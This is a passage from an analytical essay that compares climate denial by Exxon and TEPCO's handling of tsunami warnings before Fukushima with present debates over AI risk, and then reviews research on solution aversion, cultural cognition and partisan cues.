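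Supran and colleagues searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections, dated between 1977 and 2003. Twelve came from models the scientists had built or run themselves, usually with academic colleagues. Supran's team digitised the graphs and compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They compared the rate of warming per decade, and also the amount of warming for a given change in radiative forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap. The second comparison does not penalise a good climate model if its users guessed wrongly how much carbon dioxide people would emit.

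A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Some graphs contained several scenarios. Counting each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. The lowest and highest of these pass rates give the study's headline result that between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate.

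Passing is easier for a forecast with wide error bars, so Supran and colleagues also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of a forecast of no warming)

A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does worse than assuming no change scores below zero. The 16 projections averaged 67%, so their errors were typically about a third as large as those of a forecast of no warming. The company's own models averaged 72% on one comparison and 75% on another. Academic and government models from the same era averaged 69%. The 1988 projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress scored between 38% and 66% on the first comparison. Not every company forecast was good, and the earliest one clearly overestimated the warming.

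The company's public statements were very different:

| Question | Company scientists | The company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone tell whether humans are causing warming? | From 1979 to 1985 they expected the effect to be detectable around 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 it said uncertainties still limited any objective measurement of the human role |
| Is an ice age coming? | A 1977 briefing showed carbon dioxide making the Earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | In 1997 Lee Raymond, later ExxonMobil's chief executive, recalled "prophets of doom" who had predicted an ice age |
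| Does it matter whether carbon dioxide reaches 600 parts per million or 450? | A 1982 projection implied about 1.3°C more warming at 600 | In 2015 the chief executive Rex Tillerson said "the models simply are not that good" |

Raymond cited a supposed false alarm about an ice age to discredit valid warnings about global warming. Only about 14% of peer-reviewed climate papers published between 1965 and 1977 predicted cooling.

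Supran and Oreskes disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns for institutions to sell their fossil-fuel shares. They are not neutral, but anyone can check the scores against the temperature record. A better defence of the company is that it did not keep all of this secret, since five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers. That does not rebut the charge that its executives and advertisements contradicted work its scientists had published under their own names.

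The date of each statement matters too. A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The uncertainty was real then, and the IPCC did not announce that it had detected a human influence on temperature until 1995. But Raymond was denying the evidence when he said on television in 2005 that the science was "not there" to decide whether humans were responsible.

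### From denying warming to arguing for delay

As outright denial became harder to sustain, opponents of climate policy relied more on arguments that accept warming and still justify doing little about it. Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*, identified twelve, in four groups:

- **Somebody else should act first.** Consumers should change their habits, bigger polluters should go first, or rivals will take advantage of any country that cuts its emissions.
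- **Mild measures are enough.** New technology will arrive in time, cleaner fossil fuels are part of the solution, ambitious targets already show leadership, or voluntary schemes will do.
- **The remedy is worse than the problem.** Climate policy will hurt the poor, threaten living standards or lose public support unless it is perfectly designed.
- **Nothing will work.** Societies cannot change that much, or it is already too late.

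The British politician Nigel Farage objected to closing aluminium smelters in a country that produces 1.8% of the world's carbon dioxide. Even if his figure is right, almost every country could make a similar argument, and if they all acted on it, none of them would cut emissions.

Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that these arguments often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. Climate policy can hurt poor households, for example. They judge an argument by whether the speaker also counts the harm from doing nothing and the benefits of acting, such as cleaner air. Someone who worries about fuel bills and proposes a rebate passes this test, unlike someone who mentions the poor only when a carbon tax is on the agenda.

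The researchers drafted the list from their own expertise, then refined it using news reports and testimony to the Massachusetts legislature. It helps readers recognise these arguments, but it cannot show how common each one is or how much delay it caused.

### What the delay cost

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP, 2019) calculated that global emissions would have to fall by 7.6% every year from 2020 to 2030, a total cut of more than half, to get on track for limiting warming to 1.5°C. If serious action had begun in 2010, annual cuts of 3.3% would have been enough, according to Eco-Business' *World heading for 3.2C temperature rise*. For the 2°C limit, the decade's delay raised the required annual cut from 0.7% to 2.7%.

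Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports emissions of 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, compared with the 55.3 billion UNEP had given for 2018. UNEP now calls a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable", and even in its most favourable scenario warming peaks at around 1.7–1.8°C. Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* (2026) reports that every five more years of emissions at current levels adds about 0.1°C to the peak.

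These figures measure the effect of delay from all causes, and organised doubt is only one of them. Between 2010 and 2020 nearly every government accepted the science and adopted the Paris Agreement, yet emissions kept rising. Much of the growth was in China and India, where cheap coal and rapid industrialisation contributed far more to it than American think tanks did. Clean energy was also expensive for most of the period. Wind and solar did not become the cheapest sources of electricity in most places until about 2019.

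Free-riding also delayed action. A country pays the full cost of its own emission cuts but shares the benefit with the whole world, so each has a reason to wait for others to cut first. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. Its supporters included senators who fully accepted the science. Party division and voters' dislike of higher fuel prices added to the delay.

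Still, these causes are hard to separate. A senator who thinks the science is shaky will also think the costs are not worth paying, and the Global Climate Coalition had been lobbying for years before the vote. The United States has also emitted more carbon dioxide over time than any other country, so its reluctance gave others an excuse. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of the delay organised doubt caused, but it was probably a major cause in the United States and a secondary one worldwide. Its share is probably larger for tobacco, where free-riding is hardly an issue because a country that reduces smoking gets most of the benefit itself.

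### How well the comparison fits AI

Yampolskiy argues that climate denial caused dangerous delays and that denial of AI risk could do the same. The comparison fits some AI hazards fairly well and others poorly.

The comparison with climate change is weakest on the strength of the evidence for the largest dangers. Exxon's scientists used well-understood physics to predict a rate of warming in degrees per decade, which later temperature measurements could test. There is no comparable theory for loss of control of AI, and no way to calculate a skill score for a 5% chance of extinction. Forecasts of how quickly models will master longer hacking tasks can be tested, because AISI can measure the result. Yampolskiy believes that denying AI risk is scientifically unsound because somebody could deliberately design a malicious AI. That possibility is a good reason to accept that a hazard exists, but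 it gives little indication of how likely or how large the harm would be.

Experts also disagree much more about AI risk than climate scientists did about warming. Raymond was wrong to say in 2005 that many scientists rejected the IPCC's view, but AI experts do disagree about loss of control. An AI company could still exploit that disagreement, as Exxon exploited real uncertainty about warming in 1988. But a politician who asks for more evidence before legislating against loss of control has a stronger case than one who asked for more evidence of warming in 2005, and people now also dispute how much evidence to require.

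In terms of observed harm, AI fraud and AI-assisted cyberattacks resemble climate change after 1995, when scientists could already measure the effect and the remaining argument was about how large it was and what to do about it. Loss of control is closer to climate change around 1980, when the effect was still a forecast. Even this comparison may overstate the strength of the AI forecast, because the climate forecast had a much stronger basis in physics.

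AI could be worse than climate change in one respect, which is speed. Yampolskiy compares a gradual rise in AI capability to warming of a few degrees over a century, and a sudden leap to superintelligence to warming of 100 degrees in a week. If he is right about the leap, there would be no time to correct a missed warning, whereas each year of delay on climate change has made the problem worse by a fairly predictable amount. Because the sudden leap is itself a disputed forecast, it can't be used as evidence that sceptics are wrong, but it is a reason to prepare in case they are.

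### An industry that issues the warnings

AI differs most from tobacco and oil in who gains from doubt. The tobacco and oil companies that knew most about the hazard led the effort to play it down, while some of the AI companies that know most are among the most vocal in warning about it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Anthropic has published details of dangerous incidents involving its own models, whereas the public learned about Exxon's memos from journalists, nearly four decades after the first was written.

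Much of the organised opposition comes from other companies and from investors. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI start-ups, both opposed the bill on catastrophic risks that California's governor vetoed in 2024. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light regulation of AI. The firm has a clear motive, since an investor in young companies stands to lose from rules that make AI slower or more expensive to develop.

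This doesn't prove that the opponents are manufacturing doubt, because a firm can believe that a hazard is real and still think a particular bill is badly written. Attacks on the people who give the warnings resemble the climate campaigns more closely. Industry insiders have helped to spread the claim that AI warnings are a paid campaign. That claim is similar to the attack on Santer's integrity, though it has more truth in it.

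The companies that warn about AI risk and those that resist regulation also partly overlap. OpenAI's chief executive signed the extinction statement, but about a year later the company opposed the California bill, arguing that the federal government should handle such risks. Its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the first donors to Leading the Future. Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and, after the legislature made some of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

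Companies that warn about AI are better compared with the later opponents of climate action, who accepted the problem but argued for postponing the remedy. Several of the arguments that Lamb and colleagues list have close equivalents in AI. "If we slow down, China won't" matches the argument that rivals would take advantage. The hope that future AI systems will solve the safety problem is a form of technological optimism, and a company's promise to police itself is a voluntary scheme. Yampolskiy calls it implicit denial when a group accepts the science but fails to act on it. "Denial" is too strong a word for a company that publicly warns of extinction, because the company isn't rejecting the hazard, but the description is otherwise a fair account of how a company can warn of a hazard and still delay acting on it.

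These arguments may also be correct. If one AI company stopped, its competitors probably would take the lead, just as one country's emission cuts would do little by themselves. A reasonable test is whether the company welcomes rules that would also bind its competitors and helps to write them, as it should if rivals are the real obstacle. A company that cites its rivals as a reason to keep going but lobbies against such rules is using the argument as an excuse.

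A more direct test would be to compare AI companies' private estimates of the danger with their public statements, as Supran and colleagues did for ExxonMobil. They could do this only because the company's documents had become available, and outsiders have no comparable archive from the AI companies. Such an archive could show that executives privately thought the danger was greater than they admitted, as at Exxon, or smaller than they claimed.

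## Nuclear power: hazards dismissed and dangers exaggerated

Outsiders do have a record of what one nuclear power company privately knew about a danger. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, investigators and judges obtained internal calculations from its operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three years before the accident, TEPCO's engineers had calculated that a tsunami could flood the site, but the company had built nothing to stop one.

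After the Fukushima accident, Germany and Japan may have made the opposite mistake of exaggerating the danger. They shut down reactors that had not failed and replaced much of the lost electricity with fossil fuels. Economists estimate that the closures killed thousands of people, mainly through air pollution in Germany and underheated homes in Japan.

### What TEPCO knew before the tsunami

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps still need electricity. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the grid. Less than an hour later the tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators and switchboards, and three reactors melted down. The authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

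TEPCO had revised its estimate of the largest likely tsunami several times. The heights below are in metres above the local reference level and come from the IAEA's 2015 technical assessment, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*.

| Year | Estimated height | Basis | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 | A tsunami from Chile in 1960, as measured at a port 50 km away | Put the seawater pumps at 4 m and the reactor buildings at 10 or 13 m |
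| 2002 | 5.7 | A standard method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | Raised the pumps |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 | A large earthquake in the ocean trench off Fukushima | Asked for more study |
| 2008–2009 | Up to 9.2 | A reconstruction of a tsunami in the year 869 | Looked for old tsunami deposits and proposed more study |
| 2009 | 6.1 | The 2002 method with newer data | Raised the pumps again |

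The 2011 tsunami was 13.1 metres high at the plant, and the floodwater reached 15.5 metres.

TEPCO ran 145 simulations with the civil engineers' method in 2002, but none included a great earthquake in the trench directly off Fukushima, because there was no historical record of one there. That July, the government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could happen anywhere along the trench. It put the chance at 20% within 30 years, according to the Association for the Study of Failure, a Japanese engineering group. For any one stretch, such as the part off Fukushima, the chance was about 6%.

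TEPCO did not calculate what this meant for the plant until 2008, during a safety review the regulator had ordered. Its engineers modelled a tsunami like the destructive one of 1896, but with its source moved south to the trench off Fukushima. They calculated water levels of 8.4 to 10.2 metres in front of the reactors and 15.7 metres at the southern end of the site, where the ground was at 10 metres.

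Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, heard the results that summer. Staff had estimated that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen, or several hundred million dollars. Muto decided to have the Society of Civil Engineers review the assumptions first, and TEPCO commissioned that review in June 2009. By August 2010 an employee coordinating the work had become worried about the delay, and TEPCO set up a working group on protective measures. The official in charge of earthquake safety at the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), first saw the estimates on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. He told the company that it needed to act quickly if the numbers were right.

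TEPCO has a defence. In Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*, a spokesman described the 2008 calculation as a voluntary trial that assumed severe conditions "without reasonable wave source models". A government disaster council had decided not to plan for a great earthquake off Fukushima, and most Japanese seismologists thought the trench could not produce a magnitude 9. When TEPCO tried a probabilistic method in 2006, it estimated the yearly chance of a tsunami above 10 metres at between one in 100,000 and one in a million.

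Doubting the 15.7-metre figure was reasonable, but it did not justify leaving the plant as it was. A 6% chance in 30 years is about one in 500 per year. Even if TEPCO's managers had given the earthquake headquarters only one chance in ten of being right, they would still have faced a yearly chance of about one in 5,000 of an earthquake that, by TEPCO's own calculation, would flood the site. The IAEA notes that nuclear plants are usually expected to withstand natural events that recur about once in 10,000 years.

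A sea wall might not have saved the plant. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court, ruling on the state's liability, found that a wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have kept out the much larger tsunami that came. But there were cheaper options. TEPCO accepts in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) that waterproof battery rooms or backup power sources might have prevented the worst of the accident. In 2006 a trainee had worked out countermeasures for higher waves. The company never seriously evaluated them, though some still looked useful after the accident.

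Two other plants on the same coast did better. At Onagawa, which is closer to where the earthquake began, the original tsunami estimate was 2 to 3 metres, but the operator had built the plant at 14.8 metres, and the 2011 tsunami reached 13.8 metres. At Tokai, the operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami scenario in 2007. The work was unfinished in 2011 and some water got in, but the plant kept enough emergency power to cool its reactor. Neither operator had predicted the tsunami, but Onagawa had a large safety margin, and Tokai's operator had acted on a modest new estimate without waiting for certainty.

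### What investigators and courts concluded

The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission, which called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in its 2012 report. It found that TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level could cut off all power. The commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company. NISA depended on the companies for expertise and belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Power companies had also improperly influenced the civil engineers' tsunami method, which NISA then accepted as the standard. The civil engineers were therefore not independent of the industry when TEPCO asked them to check its alarming result.

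The IAEA's technical assessment avoids assigning responsibility, but its findings are also severe. Japan had relied on a few centuries of its own records when it could have looked at similar trenches elsewhere. Earthquakes of magnitude 9.5 in Chile and 9.2 in Alaska, both in the 1960s, were reason enough to assume the Japan Trench could produce a magnitude 9 earthquake. That is easier to see in hindsight, although international guidance from 1979 already advised engineers to assume an event worse than the historical maximum. The IAEA also concluded that TEPCO should have put temporary protection in place while experts checked the new estimates. NISA had never asked for the tsunami reassessments or formally reviewed them, and the tsunami part of its safety review was not due until 2016.

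*Japan Thought Major Nuclear Accident Was ‘Simply Unthinkable’, Says IAEA Fukushima Report* (Dalton, 2015) covers the IAEA director-general's broader conclusion that a major cause of the accident was a widespread belief that Japanese plants were too safe for it to happen. The operators accepted that belief, and the regulators did not challenge it.

Japanese judges have disagreed about whether individual TEPCO executives were at fault. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen in damages. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court found "considerable scientific reliability" in the government's 2002 assessment and held that nuclear operators must guard against even remote possibilities. The Tokyo High Court reversed the order in June 2025. Nuclear Engineering International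 reports that the presiding judge thought TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not a sufficient basis for urgent construction work. U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima* attributes the split to the lower court treating the assessment as a credible warning and the higher court treating it as one opinion among many.

In a separate criminal case, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two executives in March 2025, finding that a tsunami of that size was unforeseeable, Newsday reports. These rulings don't show that TEPCO acted sensibly, because sending people to prison or making them pay ruinous damages properly takes stronger evidence than deciding to waterproof a battery room.

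### The safety myth

Japanese critics use the phrase "safety myth" for the claim that a serious nuclear accident could not happen in Japan. Power companies and officials used this assurance for decades to win the consent of towns near the plants. The assurance made later safety improvements awkward, because residents could reasonably ask why a plant they had been told was safe needed a higher seawall.

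According to TEPCO's 2013 account, its design staff assumed that "just acknowledging the necessity of a tsunami countermeasure" would mean admitting that the plant was unsafe, and they expected residents and regulators to respond with excessive demands. An earlier paper from the company's reform task force (TEPCO, 2012) listed fears that publishing the tsunami studies might lead to an immediate shutdown, and that new equipment for severe accidents might alarm local people and strengthen the anti-nuclear movement. Opponents were also suing to revoke plants' permits, and any admission could have become evidence in court. For similar reasons, the power companies' federation fought a proposal to make severe-accident measures compulsory.

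The promise of absolute safety also affected which solutions engineers looked for. TEPCO says its staff believed that only measures that kept a tsunami out completely would satisfy the public. They studied an expensive sea wall and gave little thought to keeping the reactors cool if water got in. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US regulator had ordered American plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site, for instance by using fire engines to inject cooling water. TEPCO's workers had to improvise very similar methods in 2011. The company also knew that floods had knocked out equipment at nuclear plants in France in 1999 and India in 2004, but it drew no lesson about its own.

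TEPCO wrote the 2013 account after critics had called its first internal investigation self-justifying, but the new account may still understate the responsibility of the people in charge. It blames a mindset shared by thousands of employees, although particular managers decided to wait. Money probably mattered at least as much as the mindset. TEPCO admits that its managers saw keeping the reactors running as their main challenge and further safety measures as a cost risk. The safety myth gave them a respectable reason not to spend the money, and after the accident it left the public with little reason to trust the industry.

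### Chernobyl

The operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, did not know about a dangerous flaw in their reactor, whereas Japanese engineers could read the warnings about tsunamis. The reactor's control rods had graphite sections at their lower ends. When operators inserted fully withdrawn rods to stop the reactor, the graphite could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction at the bottom of the core. Engineers noticed this in 1983 while testing a reactor of the same type at Ignalina, in Lithuania. The designers wrote to other plants and promised changes but did not make them, and the operating instructions never included the warning.

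On 26 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl pressed the emergency shutdown button at the end of a badly run test, and the power surged. The reactor exploded within seconds. Soviet officials blamed the operators, who had broken several rules, and the IAEA's safety advisers at first largely agreed. In 1992, with more information, the advisers put much more of the blame on the reactor's design and on the officials who had known of a flaw in it and failed to act. The advisers noted that many of those officials believed the conditions in which the flaw mattered would never occur.

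### What it cost to close reactors

Radiation from Fukushima has killed very few people so far. International House of Japan (2026), a policy and cultural institute in Tokyo, presents a ten-year review of the accident that found no deaths from direct radiation exposure. The government has accepted one plant worker's death from lung cancer as radiation-related for compensation purposes. The evacuation did much more harm. Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, many of them among old people moved out of hospitals and care homes. In 2017 British engineers led by Philip Thomas found it hard to justify relocating anyone on grounds of radiation alone.

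Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied the effects up to 2017 in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices and nuclear output. They used it to simulate the German power system with and without the closures, and estimated the extra pollution and resulting deaths.

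Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In the 2019 version of the paper, Jarvis and his colleagues estimated about 1,100 extra deaths a year and a total cost of $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from the deaths. The version published in 2022 gives a lower cost of €3–8 billion a year. In both versions, the costs far exceed any plausible benefit from avoiding accidents and nuclear waste.

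A rough calculation supports them. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, with two very large accidents, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, eight reactors would have one such accident about every 1,250 years. If each accident cost $200 billion, roughly the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima, the average cost would be $160 million a year. The risk would have to be about 20 times higher to match even the low end of the 2022 estimate.

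The main dispute is over what would have happened otherwise. Germany had already decided on a phase-out in 2002, extended its reactors' lives in 2010 and reversed that extension after Fukushima, so some reactors would have closed anyway. Supporters of the phase-out also argue that it built political support for wind and solar power, which a simulation of existing power plants can't capture. The death toll is a statistical estimate that depends on how dangerous fine particles are at fairly low concentrations, and nobody can identify the individual victims. Coal smoke is still harmful even if these objections are right. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato estimated in 2019 that Germany and Japan could have avoided about 28,000 deaths between 2011 and 2017 if they had cut fossil fuels instead of nuclear power.

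In Japan, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied deaths from cold weather. After the reactors stopped, imported fuel raised electricity prices by up to 38% in some regions, and people used less electricity. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. The economists compared these increases with deaths in cold weather in 21 large cities. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 and concluded that stopping the reactors had killed more people than the accident.

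That conclusion needs an extra assumption. Neidell and his colleagues put deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and future deaths from radiation at about 130, which together slightly exceed the 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities. But those cities contain only 28% of Japan's population. If the rest of the country suffered at the same rate, the total would be about 4,600. That may be too high, since many people in the colder regions heat their homes with kerosene, but the estimate also leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found in 2023 that Japan's energy-saving campaigns also increased deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

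An initial shutdown was easier to defend in Japan than in Germany. Japan's regulator had failed to check whether Fukushima could survive a large tsunami, so nobody could be confident about the country's other reactors. Keeping most of them closed for years was harder to justify. Only nine had restarted by the end of 2020. Germany faces no comparable tsunami risk. Its Reactor Safety Commission inspected the plants in 2011 and found them fairly robust, although the oldest had weak protection against a plane crash.

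### How far the nuclear comparison applies to AI

An AI company could easily repeat TEPCO's worst mistake. TEPCO sent its own engineers' warning to outside experts and did nothing to protect the plant in the meantime. An AI company could respond to a worrying test result in the same way, by commissioning another evaluation while it continued to sell the model. Companies can also act sooner. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic applied stricter security to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. But Anthropic wrote the policy that required this and can change it, so the public depends on the company's continued willingness to act against its commercial interests.

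Regulators can also become too dependent on AI companies. The companies have most of the expertise and can offer officials much better-paid jobs. Outsiders often learn about dangerous behaviour only because a company reports it, as Anthropic did after its hacking tests. AISI provides a more independent check, but it does not license models. Japan's experience suggests that formal independence would not be enough, because NISA also relied on technical standards that the industry had helped to write.

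The safety myth is a weaker match for AI. Leading AI companies have publicly warned that their technology could be catastrophic, so announcing a new safeguard doesn't contradict a promise of perfect safety. The problem is more likely among businesses that sell AI products to hospitals, schools or banks. A company that has told a hospital its diagnostic software is safe may hesitate to issue a correction that looks like an admission of fault, particularly if patients are suing.

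Precaution about AI can also have hidden victims. The deaths from German coal smoke were spread across the country and attracted far less attention than Fukushima. If a government banned an AI system that would have caught tumours earlier, few patients would know that the ban had harmed them. How much harm a ban does depends on what people use instead. Closing reactors was harmful largely because coal replaced them, and a ban on medical AI would do little damage if doctors performed just as well without it.

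Like the climate comparison, this one fails where the estimates depend on physics and experience. Engineers knew what seawater would do to a generator, and the dispute was about how likely a large enough tsunami was. Earthquakes leave historical and geological records, and reactors have thousands of years of combined operation. This knowledge lets analysts estimate the yearly chance of flooding or compare the harm from nuclear accidents with that from coal smoke. There is no similar record for loss of control of AI, so a calculation that put its risk below the harm from delaying AI would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it.

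Nuclear plants also need a licence before they can operate, while most AI systems do not. A licence lets officials demand evidence while a design is still easy to change, but it is much less useful if nobody updates it. When the tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi, the official tsunami height used in the plant's design was still the 3.1 metres that TEPCO had submitted in 1966.

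## Why warnings are rejected: interests, worldviews and party

TEPCO's managers had scientific reasons to doubt the forecast of a 15.7-metre tsunami, but they also knew that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen. People who reject a warning often have mixed reasons. They may find the arguments weak, but they may also have money at stake, dislike the proposed remedy, belong to a group that laughs at the danger or trust a politician who does.

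People's interests, worldviews and party loyalties can lead them to reject a warning, but this does not show that the warning is correct. The same influences can make people accept a warning too easily, as when someone who already dislikes an industry hears that its product is dangerous.

### Financial interest

Yampolskiy quotes the novelist Upton Sinclair on how hard it is for a man to understand something "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". He thinks AI developers fear that one concession on safety would lead to others, and eventually to a moratorium or a ban. He argues by analogy with tobacco and oil, and offers no data on AI developers.

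Better evidence comes from a 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, which examined 106 review articles about passive smoking. Among reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. Industry money may not have changed anyone's mind, because companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm. Either way, readers who relied on those reviews got a skewed picture.

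People can also profit from alarm. Safety researchers depend on grants that would shrink if the danger vanished, and an AI company might welcome rules that it can afford and its smaller rivals can't. Pride may matter as well as money. Yampolskiy cites Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, as suggesting that people may resist the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their sense of self-worth. Pride could equally draw people to the idea, since it is flattering to think they are building the most important machine in history or saving the world from it.

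### Solution aversion

Solution aversion means doubting a problem because one dislikes the proposed remedy. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested the idea in four studies, three on environmental science and one on crime.

In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read the same statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, then evaluated a policy for dealing with it. Some saw a regulatory policy, such as a carbon tax, and others saw a free-market policy, such as innovation in green technology. Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) reports that only 22% of the Republicans who saw the regulatory policy believed temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who saw the free-market policy. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats.

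Liberals behaved similarly when the subject was violent home break-ins. If the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, so only a few dozen Republicans can have seen each climate policy, and the true gap could be much smaller than 33 points. Dislike of the remedy also may not have distorted anyone's judgement. A person who sees a temperature forecast next to a proposed tax may suspect that the forecaster wants the tax and trust the forecast less, which isn't unreasonable. Others may have answered in protest.

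Warnings about AI takeover usually come with calls for slower development, government approval of new models and international treaties. People who distrust government or want America to stay ahead may dislike all three, and so have a motive to doubt the danger. The same proposals give people who have long wanted to rein in technology companies a motive to believe in it. The climate experiment found no sign of this second effect, since Democrats believed the forecast equally whichever policy they saw, but many of them probably accepted it before the experiment.

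### Cultural cognition

According to the theory of cultural cognition, people tend to judge a risk the way the group they identify with does. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this theory against the simpler explanation that people who don't worry about climate change don't understand the science.

Researchers asked a representative sample of 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10. They also tested respondents' knowledge with questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, set them mathematical word problems and measured their values on two scales. "Hierarchical individualists", who are comfortable with social rank and dislike collective interference, rated the risk at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who want more equality and more collective provision, rated it at 7.4.

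Concern fell very slightly as knowledge and numerical skill rose, and the gap between egalitarian communitarians and hierarchical individualists widened. If ignorance explained the gap, concern would have risen with knowledge and the two groups would have converged. The correlation between concern and the score for knowledge and numerical skill was 0.08 among the egalitarians and −0.12 among the individualists. Both correlations are tiny, so the important finding is that knowledge mattered little compared with values. The gap also widened with knowledge for nuclear power.

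Kahan and colleagues suggest that this behaviour makes sense for each individual. One person's opinion has no measurable effect on the climate, but it can drive away their friends. An oil worker in Oklahoma City could be shunned for worrying about climate change, as could an English professor in Boston for calling it a hoax. Society suffers if everyone chooses beliefs this way. The survey could not test this motive, and Kahan and colleagues present it as a provisional explanation that needs experiments.

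According to the same theory, egalitarians are suspicious of commerce and industry and so are inclined to believe that both are dangerous. This would have helped them accept a well-supported warning about the climate. It may also have made them too ready to accept exaggerated fears of nuclear power, the kind of mistake that probably led to deaths in Germany.

Later work has challenged the idea that skilled reasoners are the most biased. In an experiment by Kahan and others, people read a table of invented results about gun control, and the most numerate participants were the most divided by party. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their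 politics. But more numerate participants did better whether or not the answer suited them, and their politics affected them as much as everyone else. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* also found bias towards people's existing views. More numerate participants were better at telling two invented studies apart, but it remained unclear whether they were less biased.

Group loyalty affects how people read evidence, but there is little reason to think that being good with numbers strengthens this effect. The 2012 survey result may still hold, because it measured how worried people were, not how well they read a table. It may simply reflect that well-informed people know better what their side thinks.

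### Cues from political leaders

Few people read climate models or AI test reports, so many take their view of a hazard partly from what politicians say about it. Political scientists call these statements cues. People can follow a cue from their own side or react against one from the other side.

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue that a reaction of this kind made Republicans more sceptical about climate change. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls with a computer analysis of news coverage, covering 1986 to 2014. Scepticism, including among Republicans, changed along with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. This correlation could have other explanations. For instance, Democrats may talk about the climate most when a climate bill is before Congress, and the bill itself may put Republicans off. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment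 with 3,000 Americans, which gave more support to a causal effect.

The Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, uses the same idea to criticise the usual account of climate denial, arguing that Republican voters heard about the danger overwhelmingly from politicians they opposed. If that is right, fossil-fuel campaigns were only part of the reason for their doubt, and some sincere warnings made it worse.

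A single message usually has a modest effect. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* measured support for cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight. Among both Republicans and Democrats, support was about 0.4 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10 when the messenger came from the respondent's own party rather than the other party. Trust in the messenger was more than one point higher.

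Research on COVID-19 gives a mixed picture of Donald Trump's influence in particular:

- *Endorsements vs. information* found that Trump's endorsement polarised people's responses to vaccination, whereas nonpartisan information rarely did.
- Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, spent $100,000 showing YouTube users a 27-second video of Trump's comments about the vaccine. They estimated 103 extra vaccinations in the average treated county, or about 104,000 altogether. That would be less than a dollar each, but the statistical evidence was weak (a one-tailed p-value of 0.097).
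- *How Bad is it?* found no direct effect of Trump's rhetoric on how serious Republicans thought the pandemic was. The experiment took place in June 2020, after Republicans had already become much less concerned, so his supporters may have absorbed his view before it began. This is plausible, though it is an explanation produced after the prediction had failed.

### Baum's 2018 warning about politicised scepticism

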